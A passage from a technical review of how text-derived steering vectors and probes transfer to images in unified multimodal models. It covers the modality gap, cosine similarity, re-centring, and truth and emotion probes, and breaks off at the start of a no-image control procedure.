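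The models also differ in which weights process text and images. BAGEL's image weights learn throughout training to respond to the activations of words, because they must draw pictures from prompts. Its language weights learn about pictures mainly through the vision encoder, so they are trained much less to respond to activations from the pathway that generates pictures. If Wang and Li took their image vectors from that pathway, the language weights would have had little training in responding to them. In UniAR, the same weights process both kinds of token at every layer.

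Kang and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this. They trained unified models to improve a skill in either understanding or generating images, and tested whether the same skill improved in the other task. The skill transferred consistently in models with a fully shared network and a single visual encoder, and little or not at all in loosely coupled ones. These results are only suggestive about steering, because the experiment changed the models' weights through training and tested transfer between two uses of images.

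Separate weights can't be the whole explanation. Zeng and colleagues mention that Wang and Li also saw limited transfer in autoregressive models, which generate images token by token as UniAR does. Emu3.5 and Liquid, which share all their weights, had recoveries of only 0.37 to 0.59 on text in their early and middle layers, so the two studies roughly agree there. The strong evidence for transfer from images to text comes from UniAR and from some late layers with doubtful baselines.

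Zeng and colleagues chose UniAR after trying other unified models, according to their account of how the project developed. They started with Janus and UniToken, two earlier models that gave encouraging results for a few concepts but drew distorted faces. They also experimented with BAGEL, but its diffusion-based generator added complexity and they weren't sure how unified it really was. They settled on UniAR after quick tests in which even concepts that had failed in earlier models, such as depth, looked promising. They had good reasons for this choice, including image quality, but it makes the UniAR results better evidence of what a unified model can do than of how unified models usually behave.

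The two studies made their image vectors from different material. Zeng and colleagues used pairs of edited pictures in which nearly everything but the concept stayed fixed. If Wang and Li read activations while the model generated pictures from two different prompts, the pictures probably differed in more than the concept. Averaging over many pairs would remove some of these extra differences, but the vector could still be noisier, and a noisier vector would transfer worse by both studies' measures.

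No single experiment separates these explanations, because BAGEL and UniAR differ in weights, training objectives and image representation, and the studies also differ in source data and tests. Running Zeng and colleagues' picture pairs and judge on BAGEL would show whether the model matters. To find out whether the choice of test matters, UniAR could be steered with the same vectors and asked questions with fixed answers. This second experiment is much easier and might resolve most of the disagreement.

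It is still unclear why UniAR does so well. Its image tokens align with language, and for several concepts its text-derived and image-derived vectors point in more similar directions than Emu3.5's do. But UniAR also differs from the other two models in size, training data and image quality. To test the effect of its tokens, researchers would need to compare two versions of one model that differ only in the kind of image token they use.

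A related failure occurs without steering. *Modal Aphasia*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, reports that leading models can reproduce famous film artwork almost perfectly but confuse crucial details when asked to describe it in words. Controlled experiments on synthetic data showed the same gap in several architectures. Recalling a film poster differs from shifting a mood, but in both cases a model has less access to something when it writes than when it draws.

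### Edited facts that don't reach the picture

Experiments on knowledge editing suggest that not everything that affects a model's text also affects its images. A knowledge edit changes a model's weights so that it states a new fact, such as that apples are blue. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) made such edits through text in three unified models, Ovis-U1, BLIP3o-4B and OmniGen2. They then asked for pictures with prompts that named the subject but not the new fact, and had a vision-language model check whether each picture matched that fact.

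Up to about 92% of the edits succeeded in text, but the best overall result for images was 18.5%. That result came from BLIP3o-4B, where the same editing method succeeded 76.3% of the time in text. In Ovis-U1, the method that worked best for images succeeded 9.7% of the time in images and 72.2% of the time in text.

Part of the gap comes from the tests. A text edit only had to make the first token of the new answer the model's most likely next token, which is a low bar. The picture tests included crowded scenes and things made from the subject, where the new fact had to carry over. Such cases are known to be harder for editing in text too. But test difficulty probably doesn't explain all of a gap this large.

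Gao and colleagues argue that the change to the model's text representations is too weak, or points the wrong way, by the time it reaches the part that generates the image. In models that pass text to the image generator through a connecting layer, that layer can filter out much of the change. In models without such a layer, the change may reach the generator but fail to override the model's strong association between apples and red. They had the edited model first write out its knowledge about the subject, then generate the picture from that text and the original prompt. This improved picture accuracy in every combination of model and editing method they tried, by up to 18.6 percentage points. The conference summary of *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* adds that the method nearly tripled accuracy in the models with the worst bottleneck.

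These results don't contradict the success of text-derived steering vectors. An edit has to change what the model recalls about apples, and that change then has to carry over from the prompt to the image. Zeng and colleagues add their vector directly to the image tokens, at many layers' worth of strength if needed, so it doesn't depend on this transfer. If such a vector turned apples blue, that would not be evidence that the model draws them blue because it believes apples are blue.

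## Why a direction can transfer when text and image activations lie far apart

Text-derived vectors steered images in the unified models despite the modality gap, the separation between text and image activations. This is possible because a direction is a difference between two points, and the difference between two text activations can match the difference between two image activations even when the text pair lies far from the image pair.

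### How large the gap is

Researchers first described the gap in models like CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for captions. Training pulls each picture's output vector, or embedding, towards that of its caption, but *Mind the Gap* (2022) showed that the embeddings still form two clusters, one for pictures and one for text. Researchers usually measure the gap as the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector. *MaLoRA* (2025) applies a version of this measure inside multimodal language models, after rescaling every vector to length one. *TokenSwap* (2026) instead uses "modality gap" to mean the accuracy a model loses when pictures replace words in a question.

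Another common measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 photographs with captions and computed the median cosine similarity between image and text activations at each layer. In Chameleon, a model trained from scratch to generate text and images, the median stayed below 0.10 at every layer. In Emu3, a similar model, it fell from 0.2 to 0 across the layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, an adapter-based model, it rose from 0.2 to 0.5.

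Serra and colleagues also clustered the activations without using their labels. In Chameleon and Emu3, every cluster contained only text or only images, at every layer. In LLaVA-OneVision, Janus and VILA-U, the clusters became mixed in the later layers. Janus and VILA-U generate images but started from text-only language models.

Serra and colleagues suggest that a model keeps text and images further apart if it has to generate both, if it learned both from scratch, and if its image tokens encode local visual detail instead of meaning. The six models they compared differ in several of these respects at once, so the comparison can't show how much each one matters. For adapter-based models, *Process then Retrieve* (2026) suggests that the gap arises because the image encoder has already built meaning into the image tokens, while word tokens still need processing. In its experiments, replacing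 image tokens with the word tokens closest in meaning made the model pay more attention to those positions.

In UniAR's middle layers, Zeng and colleagues found an average raw cosine similarity of 0.65 between random text and image activations, compared with 0.75 between random text activations and 0.74 between random image activations. Most of the similarity therefore comes from a component that all of the activations share. This makes the rise to 0.5 in LLaVA-OneVision weak evidence that text and images mix there, and the clusters are better evidence.

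### Distant points with parallel differences

Suppose that activations have only two numbers, and that the average activations are:

- text happy (0, 1) and text sad (0, −1);
- image happy (5, 0.5) and image sad (5, −0.5).

Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first differs between text and images, and the second varies by a much smaller amount with mood. A happy image is then much closer to a sad image than to a happy text.

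| Comparison | Distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Image happy and image sad | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Image happy and text happy | 5.02 | 0.10 |

The cosine similarity of 0.10 is about as low as those in Chameleon. Yet the two happy-minus-sad vectors are

text: (0, 1) − (0, −1) = (0, 2)

image: (5, 0.5) − (5, −0.5) = (0, 1)

These are parallel, with a cosine similarity of 1. Both image activations contain the 5, so subtraction removes it. The text-derived vector therefore steers images correctly if the strength is right. Adding half of it to the sad image gives the happy image, (5, 0.5). Adding all of it gives (5, 1.5), which is three times as far along the mood direction as any image in the example.

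### What the gap does to a probe

A probe is more fragile, because it multiplies its weights by the whole activation, including the 5. Take a probe trained on the two texts, with weights w = (0.2, 1) and no bias term. It scores the happy text 1 and the sad text −1, so it gets both right. On the images, its scores are

happy: 0.2 × 5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5

sad: 0.2 × 5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

Both scores are above zero, so the probe classifies both images as happy. But it still gives the happy image the higher score.

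Accuracy and AUROC, two common measures of a probe, give very different results here. Accuracy, the share of inputs on the correct side of the threshold, is 50%, no better than guessing. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is 1, the best possible value. It doesn't depend on the threshold, because it is the probability that a randomly chosen happy input scores higher than a randomly chosen sad one, with ties counting as half.

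An accuracy of 50% on images could therefore mean that the direction carries no information about mood in images, or that the threshold is in the wrong place. An AUROC near 0.5 suggests that the direction is the problem, and an AUROC near 1 suggests that the threshold is. An AUROC near 0 would mean that the direction separates the images but with the labels reversed. Even with a high AUROC, the probe still needs a threshold before it can be used to flag images.

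Re-centring fixes the threshold. The average of the two images is (5, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), which the probe scores 0.5 and −0.5. Both are now correct. The text average is already (0, 0), but in general each kind of input needs its own average subtracted. For a linear probe, this amounts to moving the threshold, because

w·(h − m) = w·h − w·m

and w·m is the same for every image (here, 1). Re-centring can therefore raise accuracy but can never change AUROC.

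Re-centring doesn't need labelled images, but it needs a suitable mix of happy and other images. If 90% of the images were happy, their average would be (5, 0.4). The happy images would then score only 0.1 after re-centring, so a little noise would push many of them below zero. Re-centring also can't help if image activations encode mood in a third number that the probe gives no weight.

The 0.2 in the probe's weights is arbitrary, because every text has 0 as its first number and any first weight gives the same scores on text. Most training methods include regularisation, a penalty on large weights, which would push this weight to zero. The probe would then score the images 0.5 and −0.5 without any re-centring.

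*Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose each image embedding equals its caption's embedding plus the same fixed vector, this vector is perpendicular to the directions in which the embeddings vary, and the embeddings average to zero in those directions. Then a regularised linear classifier trained on images does equally well on captions.

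CLIP comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. For photographs in the MS-COCO dataset, the gap vectors for different object classes had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with the overall gap vector, though the average for individual picture–caption pairs was only 0.70. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on image embeddings to detect 80 kinds of object and tested it on captions. Its macro F1, a score that balances missed objects against false detections and averages over the classes, was 67.9% on images and 54.3% on captions. Subtracting each modality's average embedding raised the caption score to 61.7%, recovering about half of the loss. Some of the remaining loss is probably not geometric, because captions often leave out objects that are in the picture.

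Other work on embeddings from such encoders has found similar limits. *TextME* (2026) uses re-centring to apply networks trained only on text descriptions to other kinds of input, and treats the centred embeddings as interchangeable. But *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) finds that re-centring helps to match images with captions but leaves the two sets of embeddings differently distributed. In *I Can't Believe There's No Images!* (2022), shifting text vectors towards the image vectors gave at most a slight gain to models trained on text and tested on images.

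*When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) points out that narrowing the average gap can reduce accuracy when a model picks one of many class names for an image. Shifting every image vector by the same g changes every image's score on a probe with fixed weights by the same amount, so the images stay in order. But if the shift changes an image's score for a class vector t by g·t, the change differs from class to class, and a different class can score highest.

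### Distances and directions in UniAR

CLIP's embeddings are the outputs of encoders trained to match images with text. Zeng and colleagues made the equivalent measurements inside the three unified models they steered. They rescaled every activation to length one, because text activations were about 19 times as long as image activations in Emu3.5 and three times as long in Liquid. For each concept, they then averaged the activations within each group, such as happy images, sad images or happy sentences.

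Zeng and colleagues found that in UniAR's middle layers, the average happy image was over ten times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad image. In their detailed results, the ratio was 53 for emotion, 10 for cleanness and 7 for depth. The corresponding ratio in the two-number example is 5.

A large ratio can come from class averages that lie close together as well as from a wide gap. The ratio for emotion exceeds 200 in Emu3.5 and Liquid, probably because the happy and sad images differ in little but the face, so their averages lie very close together.

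The text-derived and image-derived emotion vectors nevertheless had a cosine similarity of 0.47 in UniAR. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would almost always have a cosine similarity within 0.03 of zero. Zeng and colleagues conclude that text and images occupy separate regions with partly similar internal layouts, as in the example.

With a cosine similarity of 0.47, the two vectors are still about 62 degrees apart, so a step along the text-derived vector moves activations only 0.47 times as far along the image-derived direction. If only that direction mattered, the text-derived vector would need about twice the strength to have the same effect.

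These are cosine similarities between the text-derived and image-derived vectors in the middle layers, along with the recovery of the text-derived vectors on images. A dash means the image-derived baseline was too weak to use.

| Concept | UniAR: cosine | UniAR: recovery on images | Emu3.5: cosine | Emu3.5: recovery on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| Emotion | 0.47 | 1.05 | 0.09 | 1.18 |
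| Age | 0.31 | 1.29 | 0.07 | 1.64 |
| Cleanness | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Chaos | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.00 | – |
| Depth | 0.03 | 0.85 | −0.01 | 1.35 |
| Size | −0.02 | 0.73 | −0.02 | 1.44 |
| Left/right | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 | – |

In UniAR, all five concepts with a clearly positive cosine similarity transferred well to images. Size and left/right had the same cosine similarity, −0.02, but size recovered 0.73 of its baseline and left/right only 0.07.

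Across the three models, three layer ranges and the seven concepts other than left/right, the rank correlation between cosine similarity and recovery averaged over both directions of transfer was ρ = 0.38. The correlation is statistically significant, but the 63 points aren't independent, since each concept appears at three depths in each model. The correlation also differs greatly between models. The last column below uses the transferred vector's own steering score, the AUC, instead of recovery, because the AUC doesn't depend on the baseline.

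| Model | Vector and output | ρ with recovery | ρ with the vector's own AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAR | Text-derived on images | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| UniAR | Image-derived on text | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Emu3.5 | Text-derived on images | −0.27 | 0.42 |
| Emu3.5 | Image-derived on text | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Liquid | Text-derived on images | −0.12 | 0.32 |
| Liquid | Image-derived on text | 0.69 | 0.35 |

Zeng and colleagues attribute the pattern to baseline reliability, since in each model recovery correlates with cosine similarity in the transfer direction that has the strongest, and therefore most reliable, baseline. That is reasonable, but if unreliable baselines were the whole problem, the correlations should become clearer in the last column, which doesn't use baselines. Only UniAR's text-derived vectors on images give a significant correlation there. In Emu3.5, the correlation for image-derived vectors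 on text falls from 0.47 to 0.04, so it seems to come mostly from how well the text-derived baseline worked for each concept. The evidence that cosine similarity predicts transfer is therefore strong only for UniAR's text-derived vectors on images.

### Vectors that steer alike but point differently

In Emu3.5, text-derived and image-derived vectors are close to perpendicular for every concept except colour, but the text-derived vectors steer images at least as well as the image-derived ones.

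Noise in the image-derived vectors can't be the main reason for the cosine similarity of 0.09. Vectors from two random halves of the picture pairs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.45 for every concept. If random errors caused that disagreement, they would lower the full vector's cosine similarity with any other vector by only about a fifth. That is enough to reduce a similarity of 0.11 to 0.09, but not one of 0.47.

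The image-derived vectors might be stable but wrong, because averaging over every image token could consistently pick up a side effect of the edits, such as a change in texture, along with the concept. The vectors would then steer images poorly, as they do in Emu3.5, and their cosine similarity with a good text-derived vector would reflect their own quality more than transfer. This doesn't explain the result for depth in UniAR, where the image-derived vector is stable and image-derived vectors generally steer images well. Transfer for depth is good in both directions (0.85 on images and 0.96 on text) despite a cosine similarity of 0.03.

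Perpendicular vectors can also have the same effect. Suppose that activations had a third number, and that the later layers made a picture happier in proportion to the sum of the second and third. The vectors (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are perpendicular, but adding either one raises the sum by 1. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for five traits in two text models, vectors pointing in clearly different directions produced equivalent behaviour, including vectors with an added perpendicular component. It concludes that successful steering doesn't show that a vector is the model's representation of the concept. Similarly, a text-derived vector may produce happier faces in Emu3.5 without being the direction in which activations normally move for happy images.

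A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by adding the two vectors to the same image tokens in separate runs and comparing the changes they cause a few layers later. If the changes pointed the same way, the model would be converting the two vectors into the same effect. If they stayed perpendicular and only the text-derived vector made the faces happier, the problem would probably be the image-derived vector.

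Cosine similarity is therefore useful as a one-sided test. In UniAR, a clearly positive value was a good sign that a text-derived vector would steer images, but a value near zero did not indicate whether it would, as the results for size and left/right showed. Xing and colleagues swapped emotion vectors between text and images and found similar effects, even though the cosine similarities were only 0.15 to 0.31. Lee and colleagues note that unrelated concepts also usually have near-zero cosine similarity in high-dimensional spaces.

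A positive cosine similarity is also hard to interpret without a comparison. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of emotion in a speech model, compared each emotion's vector from half of the speakers with the vectors from the other half. The two anger vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.65, but anger and surprise had a similarity of 0.60, so 0.60 would have been poor evidence that two vectors both represented anger. The equivalent check in a transfer experiment is whether the text-derived "happy" vector is closer to the image-derived "happy" vector than to the image-derived vectors for other concepts.

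Cosine similarity is only one way to compare two directions. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) distinguishes between the directions of two sparse autoencoder features, the inputs that activate them, and their effects on the output. It proves that two features with perpendicular directions can be active on exactly the same inputs, and that two features with the same direction may never be active together.

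### Images built to match a word

Instead of comparing vectors from existing sentences and pictures, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, constructed images to fit a text-derived vector. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 4B, an adapter-based model with 34 layers, and did the following for more than 100 concepts at each of seven layers:

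1. They gave the model a word, such as "Jupiter", and averaged the activation over the word's tokens. They subtracted the average activation for 100 other words, which left a vector for what was distinctive about Jupiter.
2. They gave the model a plain grey image and subtracted its average activation from that of each image token. They combined the results into one image vector, giving more weight to tokens that already resembled the word's vector and to those near the centre.
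3. They adjusted the image over 600 steps to increase the cosine similarity between the two vectors. To avoid meaningless patterns that exploit quirks of one model, they built the image from components at many resolutions and applied random shifts and noise.
4. They showed the finished image to GPT-5, which had played no part in making it, and asked for a one-word guess. Usually they named the category, as in "What animal is in the image?"

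If GPT-5 recognises Jupiter, moving the image activations in the word's direction has added visual features of Jupiter to the image. A failure is much weaker evidence, because the optimisation may not have found a good image.

At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than 50% of the animals, about 70% of the seasons, 50% of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. It almost never recognised famous people, nationalities or tasks such as translating at any layer. The layer 1 result was surprising because earlier studies had found that text and images align only in the middle to late layers.

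The figures depend heavily on the hint. Without the category, only animals were reliably recognisable, at about 45% in layers 1 and 5. The hint matters most for seasons, because a blind guess among the four would be right a quarter of the time. Many of the images also contained the written word, or other words describing the concept, instead of a picture of it. Wybitul and colleagues didn't count these. These images show that a word's direction matches pictures of writing, which is a narrower kind of alignment than matching pictures of the thing itself.

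In layers 15 and 20 of Gemma 3, recognition fell almost to zero for nearly every category, and it recovered only partly in later layers. In tests on animals, InternVL 3 8B had no such collapse. A separate test helps explain the difference. Wybitul and colleagues computed the cosine similarity of the "apple" and "orange" vectors to 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of random noise. In Gemma 3, the similarities fluctuated from layer to layer and were sometimes negative. Between about layers 15 and 22, both vectors were more similar to noise than to either fruit.

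In the other layers, the apple vector was reliably more similar to apples than to oranges, and the orange vector the reverse, although the similarity values were erratic. A fixed threshold on such values would fail even where the ranking is correct, as it did for the probe that scored both images above zero. The test compares averages over 100 photographs, so it shows that the ranking is better than chance but not that the AUROC is close to 1.

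The middle-layer failure seems to come partly from averaging over image tokens. When the researchers instead used the best-matching token in each photograph, the right fruit stayed ahead in layers 15 to 22, though by a smaller margin. Zeng and colleagues also averaged over all image tokens, so some of their low cosine similarities might have the same cause.

"Layer one" here means the first layer of the language model, which the image reaches after passing through an image encoder and a connector. Gemma 3's encoder learned from images paired with text, so much of the alignment may come from there. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) tested whether image encoders use a shared representation for an object and its written name. Transfer between the two appeared in the deepest layers of CLIP, which learns from captions, but stayed near the baseline in DINO and MAE, which learn from images alone.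 A vision-language model built on DINO would be a good test of how much the language model contributes.

### Separate regions with similar layouts

Serra and colleagues found text and images nearly perpendicular at every layer of Chameleon, while Wybitul and colleagues found them aligned from the first layer of Gemma 3. The two studies used different models, but they also treated the gap between text and image activations differently. Serra and colleagues compared raw activations, which include the gap. Wybitul and colleagues subtracted separate baselines for words and images, which removes most of it. In the two-number example, subtracting each modality's own average raises the cosine similarity between happy image and happy text from 0.10 to 1.

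Zeng and colleagues used a third treatment to measure the gap. They subtracted the midpoint between the text average and the image average from both text and image activations. This puts text and images on opposite sides of zero, which is why happy images and happy sentences had a cosine similarity of −0.34 in UniAR. The same step gives −0.84 in the example. Centring can therefore make the same activations look opposed or identical, so a reported cosine similarity between text and images means little unless you know what the researchers subtracted.

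Serra and colleagues didn't compare differences between activations, so their results don't show whether Chameleon's happy-minus-sad vectors for text and images are parallel. UniAR fits their suggestion about image tokens. Its image tokens align with language, and its text and image vectors agree much more than those of Emu3.5 and Liquid, whose image tokens encode pixels.

A shared layout also doesn't mean that the model visualizes the text it reads. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, gave models code that draws rectangles and trapeziums, and asked how many of each it would draw. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral did no better than their text-only parent models, although they did much better when shown the drawing. Probes also found no more visual structure in their activations on the code than in those of the parent models. This suggests that training an adapter-based model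 mostly fits images into a layout that the language model already had, which would explain why Luo and colleagues could use task vectors from the text-only parents.

Even if text and image activations lie far apart, information from the image still has to reach the text. In Chameleon, much of it passes through a single token that marks the end of the image. When Serra and colleagues stopped the text from attending to that token, Chameleon-7B's score on questions about images fell from 0.51 to 0.25. Blocking all the other image tokens lowered it only to 0.40. LLaVA-OneVision scored 0.80 with or without access to the end-of-image token, and 0 without access to the other image tokens. Emu3 relied mostly on the end-of-image token for captions, but on questions its score was lower with the other image tokens blocked (0.42) than with the end-of-image token blocked (0.48).

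When the activation at the end-of-image token was replaced with the one from a picture of a different animal, Chameleon assigned the new animal a higher probability than the animal in the original picture in about 90% of cases. Emu3 did so in about 75% of cases. The replacement had no effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

Where a vector is added could matter as much as its direction. In Chameleon, adding a text-derived vector to the ordinary image tokens in a late layer might barely change the answer, because the text tokens get most of their information about the image from a different token. A researcher who tried only the ordinary image tokens could wrongly attribute the failure to the modality gap.

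## Text-trained probes for truth and emotion tested on images

Xing and colleagues changed how models interpreted faces by adding emotion vectors computed from stories. Probing with a text-derived direction is a different test, which checks whether the probe's scores alone can separate the pictures. Researchers have done this for sentiment and for kinds of object, but mostly on CLIP's embeddings rather than on activations inside a language model. Truth is a harder case because whether a statement about a picture is true depends on both the picture and the words.

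### Finding a truth direction in text

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, worked with LLaMA-2, a family of text-only models. They compiled sets of short statements that are plainly true or false. Each set followed one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". They found a truth direction in three steps:

1. They looked for the activations that carry a statement's truth. They asked LLaMA-2-13B whether it was true that Chicago is in Canada, then asked the same about Toronto. They copied single activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". Three groups of activations mattered: those at the city's name, those at the end of the statement, and those at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer.
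2. They chose the group at the end of the statement. They read the activation at the full stop after layer 15, this time without asking the model anything.
3. They took the difference in means between the true and the false statements, θ.

They then use θ as the weights of a probe. They report that such probes generalise about as well as probes trained with other methods, and that the directions of such probes have more influence on the model's output.

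Even within text, a truth direction found on one set of statements can fail on another. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separates true from false "larger than" statements is opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, although the two directions agree in the 70B model. The 13B model's directions for statements about cities and for their negations are roughly perpendicular. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a second feature, such as how closely two words are associated, can get mixed in with truth. For example, Beijing and China are closely associated in both "Beijing is in China", which is true, and "Beijing is not in China", which is false.

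Suppose that an activation's first number tracks truth and its second tracks association:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Negated statements | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

Training on the plain statements alone gives the probe θ = (2, 2). It scores every negated statement 0, so it cannot separate the true ones from the false ones. Averaging over plain and negated statements gives θ = (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0), which depends only on truth. For this reason, Marks and Tegmark train some probes on statements together with their negations.

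A probe might also be detecting how probable the text is. The probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives a statement about Spanish translations has a correlation of 0.95 with the statement's truth, but for negated statements the correlation is −0.89. Marks and Tegmark therefore built a control set of nonfactual text that ends in either a likely or an unlikely word. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) also tests the effect of wording by training a classifier on the words alone. When trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements and tested on Spanish translations, this classifier had an accuracy of 0.49, while the published probes for the 13B and 70B models reached 0.97, so surface wording can't explain the probes' transfer.

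Other work is more cautious about what truth probes measure. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) warns that probes trained on one or a few datasets may pick up accidental features of those datasets. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) points out that language models learn from what people write, so a truth probe probably captures the overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs.

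### Truth that depends on a picture

A face in a picture is happy regardless of any accompanying text, so a happiness probe needs only the picture. A statement such as "The car is red" is true or false only in relation to a particular car. A truth probe for images therefore has to track whether the words match the picture, which a linear probe can't compute by itself.

Let s be +1 if the words are "The car is red" and −1 if they are "The car is blue", and let p be +1 or −1 for a picture of a red or a blue car. The statement is true when s and p are equal. A linear probe that sees s and p has the score a·s + b·p + c, and it has to satisfy four conditions:

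- red words, red picture: a + b + c > 0
- blue words, blue picture: −a − b + c > 0
- red words, blue picture: a − b + c < 0
- blue words, red picture: −a + b + c < 0

Adding the first two gives c > 0, and adding the last two gives c < 0, so no choice of weights works. The probe can succeed only if the model has already compared the words with the picture and stored the result as a separate feature.

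In models such as Idefics3, image tokens contain no information about a statement that follows them. Averaging over image tokens, as Xing and colleagues do for emotion, would therefore fail for truth. The natural place to read a truth probe is the full stop at the end of the statement, where activations can depend on both the words and the image.

It is uncertain whether a truth direction learned from statements about cities would respond to whether a statement matches a picture. The most encouraging result comes from text alone, but it concerns context, which a picture also provides. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports that probes trained only on simple statements generalise well to contextual truthfulness, where what counts as true depends on the text in the prompt.

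*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a linear truth direction in a one-layer toy model. The model learns to separate true from false statements because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so the distinction helps it predict the next words. This is a reason to doubt that text-trained truth probes will transfer to images. If large models learn the distinction the same way, training on images may do less to teach it, since most captions in training data roughly match their images.

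No published experiment seems to train a truth probe on text alone and test it on statements about pictures. The closest is probably *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026), which scores the attention heads of a text-only model for truthfulness and reuses those scores in multimodal models built from it. It compares, among other pairs, Qwen2.5 and its vision-language descendant. The scores indicate which heads matter for truth, but they don't provide a direction that could classify a new statement.

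### Direct tests on objects, sentiment and emotion

For other concepts there are a few direct tests, along with same-modality results that could serve as baselines.

| Source | Trained on | Tested on | Where the probe reads | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet photographs | Short texts naming the classes | CLIP embeddings | Accuracy 85.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Short texts naming the classes | ImageNet photographs | CLIP embeddings | Accuracy 49.5% |
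| Radwan | Film-review sentences | Photographs labelled pleasant or unpleasant | CLIP embeddings | AUROC 0.771 |
| Xing and colleagues | Photographs of faces | Other photographs of faces (baseline) | Qwen3-VL-8B, layer 24, average over image tokens | Accuracy 51.4% |

Zhang and colleagues' image-trained classifier scored 85.2% on text but only 70.9% on photographs. The texts are easier to classify because they come from prompts that name the class. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak transfer from text to images to the texts' lack of variety, though 49.5% is still far above chance with 1,000 classes. Steering usually worked better from text to images than from images to text, so the opposite pattern here probably reflects the data more than a general difference between the two directions.

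Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, reports a much higher figure for sentiment. The headline result is that a classifier trained only on labelled text reads sentiment from photographs with an AUROC of 0.961. The method works like this:

1. Collect about 50 examples of each of nine emotions, average the embeddings for each emotion, and find the direction along which the nine averages differ most. This step uses photographs for images and written stories for text, so each kind of input gets its own direction.
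2. Score labelled film-review sentences along the text direction, and fit a slope and an intercept that convert the scores into a probability of positive sentiment.
3. Apply that slope and intercept to the scores of photographs along the image direction.

Only the slope and intercept carry over from text to images. If the slope is positive, neither changes the ranking of the photographs, so the AUROC stays the same. This is why the image AUROC is also 0.961 when the slope and intercept come from sound clips or recordings of brain activity. The 0.961 measures the direction found in photographs, so it doesn't show that a text probe transfers to images.

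In the same preprint, the actual test of transfer is a baseline. A classifier trained on the raw CLIP embeddings of the sentences had an AUROC of 0.771 on photographs, well above chance but far below the image direction's 0.96. A sentiment probe trained on text therefore transfers only partly to images. Transfer should be easier in CLIP's embeddings than in a language model's layers, because CLIP was trained on captioned pictures. But film reviews describe opinions rather than scenes, so text closer in content to the photographs might work better.

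When researchers probe language models on images, they mostly train the probes on images too. *Line of Sight* (2025) does this in LLaVA-NeXT, averaging activations over the image tokens. Xing and colleagues do the same when they use their image-derived emotion vectors as classifiers. On photographs showing one of six emotions, classifying with the vectors from Qwen3-VL-8B was correct 51.4% of the time, compared with 47.6% for asking the model directly and about 17% for guessing. These results provide a baseline for scoring the vectors derived from stories.

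Accuracy among a few classes is a poor measure of whether a probe can pick a concept out of a mixed collection, as Xing and colleagues' evaluation of these vectors also shows. The disgust vector computed from RAF-DB, a dataset of faces, recognised 60% of disgusted faces when the only options were the six emotions. But when the researchers ranked every test photograph by similarity to that vector, only 8% of the top 50 showed disgust, while 46% showed happiness and 44% were neutral. The six-way test leaves out neutral faces and subtracts the average activation first. A monitor running on ordinary photographs would encounter neutral faces, so the ranking is a better guide to its performance.

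Xing and colleagues fitted a rotation from text-derived to image-derived emotion vectors using five emotions and tested it on the sixth. The rotation raised the cosine similarity between matching vectors from 0.15–0.31 to 0.29–0.53 for three of their four image sources, but on the fourth, RAF-DB, the similarity reached only 0.08–0.21. A few labelled pictures of some emotions might therefore improve a text-trained probe for another emotion, but the gain depends on the pictures.

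### Reading the guess instead of the picture

A text-trained truth probe could score 85% on statements about pictures without using the pictures. "The banana is yellow" is likely to be true of any photograph of a banana, and a text-only model can predict that. Plausibility would then play the role that association plays in the toy example, and the probe would look accurate until it was tested on a picture of a green banana.

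Vision-language models often answer from such guesses themselves. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, gave models a sentence with a gap, "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and a picture in which the women play soccer and the men volleyball. With the text alone, a model may guess "volleyball". The researchers took the cases where the guess from text was wrong and counted a model as biased if it kept that guess after seeing the picture. They measured the pull of the wording as

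P(guess) / (P(guess) + P(correct word))

using the probabilities the model gives with no picture. If it gives "volleyball" 0.6 and "soccer" 0.1, the pull is 0.86. In all five models, a stronger pull went with fewer correct answers.

The models had often recognised the relevant parts of the picture anyway. In biased cases, Gemma 3 4B detected the right activity 92.9% of the time when asked directly, but rejected the misleading alternative only 16.1% of the time. A truth probe on such a model might track either what the picture shows or what the model is about to say.

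**The no-image control** separates the probe's use of the picture from its use of the words:

1. Score the probe on statements with their pictures.
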